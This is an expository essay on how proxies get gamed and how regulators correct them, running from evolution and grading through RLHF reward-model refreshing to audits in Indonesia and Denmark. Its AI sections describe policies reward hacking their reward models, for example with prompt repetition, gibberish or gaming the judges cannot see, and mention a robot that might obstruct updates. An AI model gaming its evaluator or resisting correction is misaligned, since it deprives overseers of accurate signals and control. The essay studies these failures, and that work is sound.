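The same hormones could have evolved without any test of quality. Keegan and Patten (2022), in *Selfish evolution of placental hormones*, propose that some genes spread by making pregnancies fail when the embryo doesn't inherit them. The gene for the distinctive part of LH, which is active in the mother, lies next to the corresponding genes for CG, which are active in the placenta, so a child usually inherits them together. Suppose one version of this stretch of DNA, called D, produces little LH in mothers and a lot of CG in embryos, while the ordinary version, d, does the opposite. A mother with one copy of each makes too little LH. Her embryos survive if they inherit D from either parent, because their extra CG makes up for the missing LH, but those with two copies of d may die.

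D can spread even though it harms mothers. Let t be the fraction of the vulnerable embryos that die, and s the fraction by which carrying D reduces a mother's lifetime number of children. An ordinary mother has N children, and each of her two d copies goes to N/2 of them on average. When D is rare, fathers almost never carry it, so a mother with one D copy passes it to 1/(2 − t) of her surviving children. She has (1 − s)N surviving children, so (1 − s)N/(2 − t) of them inherit D. This exceeds N/2 whenever t > 2s.

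If all the vulnerable embryos die and the mother has 20% fewer children, D goes to 0.8N children instead of 0.5N. The reduction may well be smaller, because a woman who loses a pregnancy early can often conceive again soon. D can go on to replace d completely if mothers with two copies of D have more children than those with one. Embryos would then control an essential hormone that mothers used to supply, and neither would have gained anything.

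If this is the main reason CG evolved, the rising need for hormone wasn't a regulator's correction, and the case provides little support for the speed claim. Keegan and Patten stress that both processes may have operated, perhaps at different times. Several kinds of evidence could show how much each contributed.

The most direct evidence would come from families. In some northern countries, between 7% and 42% of LH genes are a variant that makes a weaker, shorter-lived hormone, and researchers have associated this variant with repeated miscarriage. If it lies beside a strong version of the CG gene, mothers with one copy of the pair should pass it on to more than half of their children. This could happen because strong CG makes up for the mother's shortage of LH, or because all mothers test embryos for quality and those with strong CG do better. Studying fathers who carry one copy of the pair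 and whose partners make plenty of LH would help distinguish these explanations. Their children should inherit the pair more than half the time if mothers are testing embryos, but only half the time if it only makes up for a shortage.

The gene for the receptor that detects both hormones is also informative because it is on another chromosome. A change that makes the receptor less sensitive therefore can't spread by favouring embryos with a neighbouring CG gene. But McCoy and Haig's account predicts such changes, and in particular that the hormone-binding part of the receptor has evolved rapidly.

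Comparing species might also help. In a litter, CG from one embryo circulates in the mother's blood and keeps its siblings alive too, so genes like D should succeed mainly in species that bear one offspring at a time. Failed pregnancies should then be more common in those species, though this pattern could have other causes.

The hardest question is whether women lose more embryos than would be best for their lifetime reproduction. Many miscarried embryos have chromosomal abnormalities, which fits the idea of a useful test, but many embryos in general have them too. If women do lose too many embryos, that would fit Keegan and Patten's hypothesis, but an arms race between mothers and embryos might also have caused it.

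### What slows regulators down

A regulator may know that its proxy is failing and still have good reason not to change it first. Fisher's argument about sons, which helps explain why uninformative cues linger, also shows why. Suppose a female bird that ignores redness and chooses by health has offspring that are 10% more likely to survive, but her dull sons get half as many mates as red males would. Her daughters give her 10% more grandchildren and her sons 45% fewer, so she has 17.5% fewer overall. If her sons' disadvantage shrinks in proportion to the share of females that choose by health, she gains from doing so only once that share passes about 64%. No female therefore gains by changing first, even though all of them might be better off if they changed together.

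Princeton had a similar problem when it alone tried to deflate its grades, and some applicants, perhaps worried about their marks, chose to study elsewhere. The university had already noticed the inflation and was willing to correct it, so learning faster wouldn't have helped much, but an agreement with its competitors might have. A regulator in this position can add a test more easily than it can drop one, because those it judges can keep meeting everyone else's standards.

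The regulator must also account for the cost of the information it needs for a reset. In the reset example with b = 1, the net value of each period, counting both the real work and the agent's costs, is 0.5 − k/2. Suppose k stays constant within each period. If a reset costs less than 0.125, the regulator should reset every period. If it costs between 0.125 and 0.625, the regulator should reset every two periods. Above 0.625, no reset schedule produces enough value to cover its cost, and the regulator would do better to cut the reward. A regulator that tolerates a lot of gaming may therefore be acting sensibly.

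Other regulators are slow because nothing happens to them when their proxies fail, a condition John and colleagues call slack. The people in charge may even benefit from the failure. Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, points out that the winners of a competition often set its criteria. For example, scientists who succeeded under the existing measures largely decide what counts as good science.

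### What keeps regulators moving

Selection can act on regulators as well as on agents. A female that often falls for misleading signals will tend to leave fewer descendants, and a firm that pays for the wrong things may go bankrupt. John and colleagues argue that in a hierarchy this pressure passes down from level to level. Suppose a firm's managers want profit and judge the sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by the number of phone calls they make. The staff may cut calls short to fit in more, and so lose sales. If revenue falls enough, the department head has a reason to change the measure. A head who doesn't change it may lose the job, and a firm that never solves the problem may be forced out of the market.

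This pressure is often slow. Staff can learn to make short calls within a week, whereas a firm may take years to go bankrupt. Selection between species is slower still. The ornithologist Richard Prum has suggested that in some birds females' preferences have produced ornaments so burdensome that they may raise the risk of extinction. The pressure also ties a proxy only to whatever the higher level rewards. Competition may force a firm to find measures that track profit, but a profitable way of making something can still pollute a river.

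In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022), a computer model shows what can happen when selection acts only on the agents. About 100 agents compete by an imperfect proxy that never changes. Each has a habitual way of working, which the model represents as an angle θ, and chooses an effort e. The angle γ between the goal and the proxy measures how badly they are aligned. The agent's contributions are

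proxy: e cos θ

goal: e cos(γ − θ).

With γ = 45°, an agent devoted entirely to the proxy (θ = 0°) produces 1 unit of proxy and 0.71 units of goal for each unit of effort. One devoted entirely to the goal (θ = 45°) produces 0.71 units of proxy and 1 unit of goal. In each round the agents adjust their effort, which is less tiring for the more talented. Some of those with low proxy scores then drop out, and newcomers replace them, each copying the habits of a randomly chosen winner with small variations. Competition, c, is the share of agents below the survival threshold, so at c = 0.9 only the top 10% are safe.

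When agents didn't care about the goal for its own sake, moderate competition (a c of about 0.6) served the goal best over 100 rounds. Weak competition gave agents little reason to work. Under very strong competition, many gave up because they had no chance of reaching the threshold, and the others' habits moved faster towards the proxy.

Braganza then gave the agents some intrinsic motivation to serve the goal and ran the model for 10,000 rounds. The agents' habits drifted toward serving the proxy but stopped partway, whereas an earlier model by Smaldino and McElreath, which had no such motivation, predicted that scientific practices would drift all the way. The drift stopped because agents whose habits did even less for the goal got too little satisfaction from their work to put in enough effort to survive. The quality of the proxy and the strength of the motivation determined where the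 drift stopped, while competition mainly determined how quickly it got there. The best level of c fell to about 0.2. When agents could also choose their own habits, instead of only inheriting them, the average settled about twice as far from serving only the proxy.

The model has no regulator that could correct the proxy, so it can't show whether correction works. It does suggest that a slow regulator can gain time by reducing competition among the agents. If weaker competition made k double every two periods instead of every one, a reset every four periods would protect the proxy as well as a reset every two did before. Without resets, weaker competition would only delay the same outcome.

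Braganza also argues that selection on regulators protects firms but not whole social systems. A firm with useless measures may fail, but academia as a whole has no competitor that could replace it, so nothing guarantees that its measures are even slightly informative. The model does not establish this claim, which may be too sweeping, since countries copy one another's institutions. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect bad proxies to last longer in a national school system than in a shop. It is also a reason not to judge the mechanism by surviving firms and species.

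### When it pays to be slow

Agents may also behave differently when they know that the regulator will respond quickly. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, study this with Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. They show that the slower side leads, whereas most earlier work assumed that the regulator leads by announcing a rule and that agents then adapt to it. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, they do better to choose emails that will get through after it retrains than emails that only beat the current version.

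In one of their examples, a regulator predicts an outcome y by multiplying a feature x by a weight θ. Without gaming, y equals x plus some noise, so the best weight is 1. The agents want high predictions, and each can raise x by up to B. If they all raise it by μ, the best weight falls to 1/(1 + μ²), so the more they game the feature, the less weight the regulator should give it.

A slow regulator has to choose θ before the agents act. It knows that they will use the whole of B, so it sets θ to 1/(1 + B²). With a fast regulator, the agents know that more gaming will lower θ. Their gain is μ/(1 + μ²), which is largest at μ = 1, so they stop there even if they could go further. The table shows the results for B = 2, with error measured as half the average squared error beyond what noise makes unavoidable.

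| Regulator | Weight on the feature | Gaming | Agents' gain | Regulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (the regulator leads) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fast (the agents lead) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both sides do better and the agents game less when the regulator is fast, unless B is 1 or less, in which case the regulator's speed makes no difference. In a second example, where the regulator sorts agents into two classes, Zrnic and colleagues prove that a fast regulator is never worse for either side and sometimes better for both.

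However, the first example makes the regulator's task unusually hard, because the model doesn't let it subtract a constant from its predictions. Every agent raises x by the same amount, so subtracting a constant as well would cancel the gaming completely. That would be like raising the standard after a trick has spread to everyone.

Neither example shows a benefit from being slow, and Zrnic and colleagues note only that, in general, either side of a Stackelberg game may prefer to lead. But it is easy to think of cases where being slow helps. Suppose a factory pays a worker 1 for each item above a daily quota of 10, and the worker could make 15 with extra effort that feels like a loss of 3. If the quota stays fixed for a year, the worker gains a net 2 a day from the extra effort, and so makes 15. If the factory raises the quota each week to match the previous week's output, the gain lasts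 one week, after which the worker has to make 15 for no bonus. A worker who foresees this will make only 10. The factory would get more output by promising to keep the quota fixed, because raising it quickly penalizes real work as much as gaming.

Agents can also exploit a regulator's quick response. Researchers have observed ride-sharing drivers logging off together, which makes the pricing algorithm register a shortage and raise fares. The drivers then log back on and collect the higher fares. They could gain little this way if the platform set fares once a month.

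A regulator should therefore correct quickly when it can tell gaming from real work, and be more willing to commit to a rule when it can't. Telling them apart requires fresh information about the goal. The fast regulators in Zrnic and colleagues' examples see the true outcome for every agent as soon as they update. But a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and developers who retrain a reward model need new judgments of the policy's latest answers. Such regulators can't reliably correct a proxy faster than they learn where it has gone wrong, even if they can change their rules quickly.

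## Refreshing the reward model during training

Developers can correct a reward model in rounds, each of which has three steps:

1. The developers pause the policy's training, and judges compare its latest answers as they first compared the starting model's.
2. The developers train a new reward model on these comparisons, often together with older ones, or continue training the existing model.
3. They train the policy against the new reward model, starting from the latest version of the policy or an earlier one.

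The first reward model learned from the starting model's answers, few of which were very good. As *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, its scores can therefore become unreliable at the high end, which is where training pushes the policy. Suppose the judges liked the starting model's bulleted lists, which were mostly recipes and instructions. The policy may then learn to write condolence letters as bulleted lists. The old comparisons contain no such letters, so they gave the reward model no evidence against scoring them highly. A judge who sees one will probably reject it, and the next reward model can learn from that. A reward model can make this kind of error even if it does well on a fixed test set, so *EvoRS* (2026) argues for testing reward models on the answers that the policy writes during training.

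Comparing two answers reveals a flaw only if it is worse in one than in the other. If the policy now writes every letter as a list, both answers in a pair will have bullets, and developers will learn little about bullets from the judges' choices. Developers can avoid this by pairing new answers with older ones, or by sampling from several versions of the policy.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to update the reward model without collecting new judgments. After a set number of policy updates, the method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. It outperformed baseline methods on summarization and chatbot tasks, but reweighting can't provide information about kinds of answers missing from the old data, such as condolence letters written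 in bullet points.

### Interval, data and starting point

Frequent refreshes leave less time for gaming to build up, but they take more retraining. Developers can also refresh when something goes wrong instead of on a schedule. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) does this with rubrics, which are written criteria that an AI judge applies. It starts improving the rubrics when scores stay saturated, meaning the policy's answers to a prompt all score about the same and the policy has little to learn from. This trigger will miss some gaming, because a judge that clearly ranks answers by length still gives them different scores.

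Developers must also decide what to do with old comparisons. Training only on new ones fits the reward model to the current policy, but may undo corrections from earlier rounds. Pooling all the comparisons avoids this, but makes each round take longer than the last. Stored scores also go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE, a method for simulated robots that *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reviews, rescores all its stored behavior each time.

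Finally, after refreshing the reward model, developers can continue training the current policy or restart from the starting model. Continuing keeps the policy's real improvements along with any ways of exploiting the old reward model that it learned, while restarting discards both.

### Why a fixed proxy eventually does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a theoretical case for repeated updating. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, and utility U rises with each. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum. The person can describe only J of the L attributes to a robot, which gradually changes the world to increase a proxy based on those J alone.

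Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

Their example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. The table adds illustrative starting values and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

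| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy raises utility until all four attributes reach 5, and then lowers it. A second theorem gives two conditions under which utility falls without limit. One condition is that, for any level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a compact set, which means roughly that going far enough in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than u. The other is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

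Updating the proxy can prevent this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the example this is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. They prove that if the proxy covers the J most sensitive attributes, raising the proxy also raises utility as long as the state stays close to where it started. The person can then choose a new proxy before the robot goes too far. Revenue and engagement are the right choice at first, but if the robot pushes them past 5, the person should switch to diversity and well-being.

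The guarantee has four main conditions:

- The robot must not waste resources, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to gain more of something in the proxy. Against a robot that might destroy diversity for a trivial gain, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.
- The person must know which attributes are currently the most sensitive.
- The robot must not change the world too much between updates.
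- It must not obstruct the updates.

### A philosopher's objections

The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining proxy failure. The condition is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. If all four attributes in the example had started at 2, maximizing the proxy would have raised utility from 8 to 14.1. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

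Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The first theorem then implies that maximizing the proxy leaves things worse than they were. The example in the table meets this condition, because utility started at 18 and can't exceed 17.3 when diversity is zero. The condition seems plausible for many real cases, but it concerns only where optimization ends up, not how soon the harm begins.

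Neth also doubts the remedy. The person must be able to measure every attribute, since any of them may need to enter the proxy at some point, and must know the true utility to work out their sensitivities. But people use proxies because they can't measure these things. A more modest strategy is to optimize until things get worse, stop, and then look for a better proxy. This only requires the person to tell whether things are improving, though even that can be hard when harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

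Refreshing a reward model similarly doesn't require judges to write down everything they value. They only have to recognize which of two answers is better. But if they consistently misjudge some kind of answer, more rounds of their comparisons won't correct the reward model's errors on it.

### Weekly updates in 2022

Anthropic was early to refresh reward models repeatedly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and chose between their answers. The researchers mixed these choices with the older data and trained new reward models and policies. Training tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the researchers gave the crowdworkers several versions at once.

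They also checked whether fresh comparisons help when the amount of data stays the same. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection and another on the same number, with about two thirds coming from improved models, including policies from later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

The comparisons became harder to judge as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the original collection, but on only 67% of those from the refreshed policies. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Meta also worked in roughly weekly rounds for Llama 2 and kept 1.5 million older comparisons in the training data throughout.

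### How much each round helps

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured overoptimization over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used a large "gold" reward model as the judge, as Gao and colleagues had done. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models 70 million and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, they collected judgments on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

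The gap between the proxy score and the gold score narrowed with each round. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from the starting model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from that model kept positive gold scores at the same distance. But most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth, whatever choices the researchers made.

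Pooling the comparisons from all the rounds worked best. Some of this advantage must come from quantity, since by the fourth round the pooled reward model was trained on four times as much data as one that used only the latest comparisons. When the researchers sampled from all the rounds but kept the total fixed, the reward model did only slightly better than one trained on the latest data alone. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far was no better than using the newest one.

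The results depended heavily on where the policy started each round. Policies that restarted from the initial model each time were the most reliable. Those that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from early overoptimization, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was newer. Starting partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement but didn't rescue the worst runs. A better reward model evidently doesn't undo everything a policy learned from a worse one. Restarting does, but developers then have to repeat the training, and the policy loses the real progress from earlier rounds.

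These were small models, and the gold model was correct by definition. Robot tasks provide a more direct test because success is visible. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reviews an experiment in which researchers refitted a reward model to the policy's own attempts between rounds. After two rounds, success rose from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another, 8 to 12 percentage points more than with a fixed reward model.

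### Asking where the reward models disagree

Developers can learn more from each judgment by choosing which answers to compare. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small scoring heads on a shared reward model then predicted which answer would win in each pair, and the judge saw the pair on which the predictions varied most.

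They also updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. Another of their methods retrained both from scratch every 25,600 comparisons. Retraining from scratch more often would have worked better but taken too much computation, while small incremental updates take less. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method performed as well as a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons whose reward model was never refreshed.

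Fast updating alone was not enough, since earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. Their judge was simulated by a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The result is strong evidence that refreshing can make better use of a judge's time, but because the same judge supplied the comparisons and graded the final policies, the experiment couldn't have revealed a flaw that the judge missed.

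### Training the policy and reward model together

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated the reward model at every step of training on mathematics problems with known answers. After the policy wrote its solutions, a simple program picked one whose final answer matched the known one. A language model then rewrote this solution so that it reached a wrong answer, and the reward model learned to score the correct version higher. With a fixed reward model, the policy learned to game the score and its accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps, but there was no such collapse with the updated model.

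The checking program made this possible. In a preliminary test, it recognized only 63% of correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct. This made it a good source of correct examples, even though it was a poor judge of solutions in general. Many tasks have no such check.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for reward model errors before the policy could find them. They trained a separate policy to write answers that one reward model scored above average and another scored very low. Of the leading reward models they tested, one gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the reward model.

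The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model. Policies trained against it kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. The gains ended after two rounds, when the attacks stopped working, and the process took about three times the computation of normal training. The best policies were only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that developers could train for longer without damaging the policy.

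This method needs no new human judgments because it treats extreme disagreement between the two reward models as a sign of a bad answer. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the attacks but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. The method also can't find answers that both reward models overrate.

Too much of this training can do harm. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that policies drifted less when their reward models had been trained on attacks. But the strongest version of this training made the reward model worse on ordinary comparisons and did not produce significantly better policies than a medium version.

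### Flaws that the judges miss

If judges can't see a flaw, each refresh trains it into the next reward model. For example, if judges favor confident answers, the new comparisons will favor them too, and pooling these with the old comparisons gives the reward model more evidence that confident answers are better.

To show the effect in the two-effort model, suppose each refresh resets the ease of gaming to 0.25 for tricks that the judges can see. For tricks they can't see, the ease of gaming is 0.1 at the first refresh and doubles by each later one. Real work makes up 74% of the score just after the first refresh but only 35% after the fifth, and the judges would notice nothing wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns of a similar outcome, in which policy and evaluator adapt to each other until they settle on a better-hidden form of gaming. The risk seems especially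 high when a model judges its own answers, because no outside information enters the process.

Improving the judge during training can help. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reviews a project on driving decisions in which an AI agent revised the judge's rubric whenever the policy stopped improving, and asked human experts to settle disagreements. The correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85. This approach requires experts who can recognize good reasoning.

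A new reward model can also make mistakes that the old one didn't. Wolf and colleagues point out that repeated rounds may not converge on a stable reward model, one that retraining would leave unchanged. The known proof of convergence assumes that small changes in the reward model have small effects on the policy's answers, but in reinforcement learning the effects can be large. *HarnessRL* (2026) therefore tests each change to its grading criteria on the current policy before accepting it. If the change is meant to stop rewarding a trick, it must lower the scores of answers the policy has already written. Higher scores wouldn't show that the change worked, because the trick might have raised them.

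### A faster regulator or a paused agent

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the policy took 6,000 training steps for every new reward model, so it adapted far faster than the reward model did. The refreshes still helped because the policy stayed fixed while the reward model caught up. Developers can stop a training run whenever they like, whereas peahens can't halt the evolution of peacocks. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the outcome depends on how far the robot moves between updates, so stopping it early works as well as updating sooner. But developers can't tell when to stop from the reward model's own score, so they need a judge that played no part in training.

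Some of the agents in Zrnic and colleagues' examples gamed less because they expected a fast regulator to respond. A policy in ordinary training has no such incentive to game less before the reward model is refreshed, because its reward in one round doesn't depend on the next reward model.

Asghari and colleagues' method and *Cooper* make the regulator faster, but their judges were programs that returned answers almost instantly. With human judges, training would have to pause for each batch of comparisons, and 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 make about 313 batches. If 64 people worked in parallel, the pauses would total about 10 hours at two minutes per comparison. They would total more than a year if each comparison took a working day, as it might for a large piece of software. AI judges could shorten the wait, but their errors are often correlated with one another, and perhaps with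 the policy's.

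## Auditing a sample of cases

A regulator that can judge only a few cases carefully can audit a sample. An audit examines each sampled case more accurately, using more resources, and penalizes agents found to have gamed the proxy. For example, a tax office accepts most returns as filed, but checks a few against bank records and fines people who understated their income.

An audit can take weeks because the regulator audits only a few cases. If the regulator instead added another cue to the score, it would have to measure that cue in every case, so it couldn't spend much on each measurement, and agents would try to raise the cue. Audits can also deter gaming more than a criterion that the regulator draws at random after the agents have acted. An agent that is unlucky in the draw gains nothing from gaming, but an audit can leave it far worse off than if it had never gamed.

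### How a few inspections can deter gaming

In the two-effort model, the expected penalty from audits reduces gaming but leaves real work at b. If the regulator inspects each agent with probability p and charges a penalty F for each unit of gaming it finds, the agent chooses

h = k(b − pF)

or no gaming once pF reaches b. With b = 1 and a 5% chance of inspection, a penalty of 10 halves gaming and a penalty of 20 stops it. The table shows the results for k = 4.

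| Chance of inspection (p) | Penalty per unit (F) | Expected penalty (pF) | Gaming | Real work's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 4 | 20% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Without audits, the regulator's best response to such easy gaming was to cut the reward to 0.2, for a net value of 0.1 per agent. If audits stop the gaming, the regulator can keep the reward at 1, for a net value of 0.5 per agent before the expense of inspecting. If each agent has a 5% chance of being inspected, audits are worthwhile as long as each inspection costs less than 8, or eight times an agent's real work. If the regulator had to inspect everyone, the limit would be 0.4.

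These results assume that inspectors recognize gaming when they see it, that the regulator can collect the penalty, and that agents believe both. If inspectors notice only half of the gaming in the cases they examine, the penalty has to double to have the same effect. Collecting the penalty may be harder, because an agent that games by 4 units earns 5 in total but would owe 80 at a penalty of 20 per unit. If the regulator can only take back everything it paid, a 5% chance of inspection reduces the expected reward for both gaming and real work by 5%. Gaming falls from 4 to 3.8, and real work still makes up 20% of the score.

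Agents respond to the risk they perceive, so a tax office that quietly doubles its inspections won't deter any more cheating until people notice. Heavy penalties also make inspectors' mistakes more harmful. If inspectors mistake a tenth of real work for gaming, an expected penalty of 1 per unit acts as a 10% tax on real work, reducing it from 1 to 0.9.

### The theory of costly verification

The economist Robert Townsend gave the problem its standard form in 1979, in a theory of contracts between people who can check each other's statements only at a cost. Suppose a farmer owes a lender 100 after the harvest, which will be worth either 200 or 50, and only the farmer sees which. If the lender accepted whatever the farmer claimed to be able to pay, the farmer would always report a bad harvest and pay 50. In Townsend's contract, the borrower either pays a fixed sum without being inspected or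 reports being unable to pay it, and the lender then inspects and takes whatever there is. This resembles an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy serving as the inspection.

The lender doesn't need to inspect every report of a bad harvest. A farmer who has 200 and tells the truth keeps 100. One who lies keeps 150 if the lender doesn't inspect and nothing if the lender does. With a one in three chance of inspection, lying also brings 100 on average, so if farmers don't mind risk, the lender can leave two thirds of these reports unchecked. Townsend recognized that random inspection could improve on his contract. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that when agents dislike risk, the best scheme inspects at random and rewards agents whom an inspection finds honest. Liars never collect this reward, so it helps honest agents without making lying more attractive.

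Both theories require the regulator to commit in advance to inspecting. If inspections deter all lying, every inspection will find that the agent told the truth, and the regulator will be tempted to skip inspections to save money. Once agents expect this, they have reason to lie again. An audit office that finds almost nothing may therefore be deterring lies or wasting its budget, and we can't tell which from its findings alone.

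### Village roads in Indonesia

Testing whether audits work requires a measure of gaming that doesn't come from the auditors. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) built one for 608 villages in East and Central Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project and had to account for all of it. Officials could steal by paying a supplier for more rock than arrived, or by billing the project for work that villagers had done unpaid.

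After construction, Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used these data to estimate what the road should have cost, and subtracted that from what the village said it had spent to get the missing expenditure. Some sand always blows off the truck, so he also had four short test roads built honestly to measure normal losses of material.

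Before building began, officials in 283 of the villages learned that the government's audit agency would certainly inspect their project, whereas the usual chance was about 4%. Auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Olken assigned audits by subdistrict because officials might otherwise have worried about auditors visiting the village next door.

Missing expenditure on the roads averaged 27.7% in the villages without the extra audits and 19.2% in those with them. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points across several analyses, though one gave a reduction of only about five, which could have been due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. Villages audited both during and after construction lost no less money than villages whose only audit came after the engineers had measured the road.

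Almost a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for when an audit was certain. In the two-effort model, raising p from 4% to 100% would reduce gaming by about 30% only if officials expected an audit to cost them roughly a third of what they gained by stealing. Olken's evidence on the auditors also suggests that officials expected a small penalty. Villages with better administrative scores from the auditors had less money missing by the engineers' estimate, so the auditors weren't simply corrupt or careless. But most of their findings were about procedure. In 38% of villages, for example, officials hadn't followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and in 17% they lacked receipts. A missing receipt for cement is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted.

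Officials had more to fear from voters. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing expenditure to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years. Auditing and punishment thus seem to reinforce each other, as in the product pF.

Some of the gaming may also have moved to hiring, since the auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had got the jobs. About 30% of households in the survey had someone in paid work on the project. In villages facing audits, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to have such work than in other villages, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken found no clear sign that officials also hired more people with many social ties in the village, as they should have if they expected an audit and wanted workers they could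 trust. He considers these results suggestive evidence that favoritism had replaced some of the theft.

Audits can also weaken other checks. Olken tested two ways of getting villagers to hold officials to account: sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and adding anonymous comment forms. On average, neither had much effect on total missing expenditure. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, build on his experiment and report that these measures reduced missing expenditure substantially in villages without an audit, but not in villages that were expecting one. They attribute the difference to people making less effort to watch officials when they believe a competent auditor will do it. If so, auditors would reduce missing expenditure by more than the eight points Olken found in places where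 nobody else was watching, and by less where villagers already were.

### Tax returns in Denmark

Officials in Java had to be told about the coming audits, so the experiment changed the true and perceived risk together. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, came closer to separating the two. In a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, threatening to audit the return they were about to file. It told some that an audit was certain and others that the chance was one in two.

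The first round of audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and pension funds report straight to the tax authority, which is most income in Denmark. It found a great deal on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Both a previous audit and a threatening letter led people to declare more of the income that nobody else reported. Among the letters, those that said an audit was certain had the larger effect. Neither audits nor letters changed how much people declared of the income that employers and banks had already reported.

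Kleven and colleagues' results suggest that Danes are unable, rather than unwilling, to cheat on their taxes. An employer's report is a cue that is easy to collect and that the taxpayer can't easily alter, and where the tax authority had one, there was little cheating left for audits to deter. Audits matter most for the part of a proxy that depends only on what the agent reports. The effect of the letters also shows that a credible announcement can change behavior before any audit takes place, although people would presumably stop believing the letters if a tax office kept sending them and never followed up.

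### Auditors who work for the people they audit

In both experiments the auditor was a government agency, which the people it inspected could not choose or dismiss. Many auditors are less independent. Companies hire the accountants who check their books, and bond issuers often pay for their bonds' credit ratings. An auditor who depends on the audited for work is itself an agent, and its reports are a proxy that it can game. The same concern may apply to independent evaluators of AI developers and their models.

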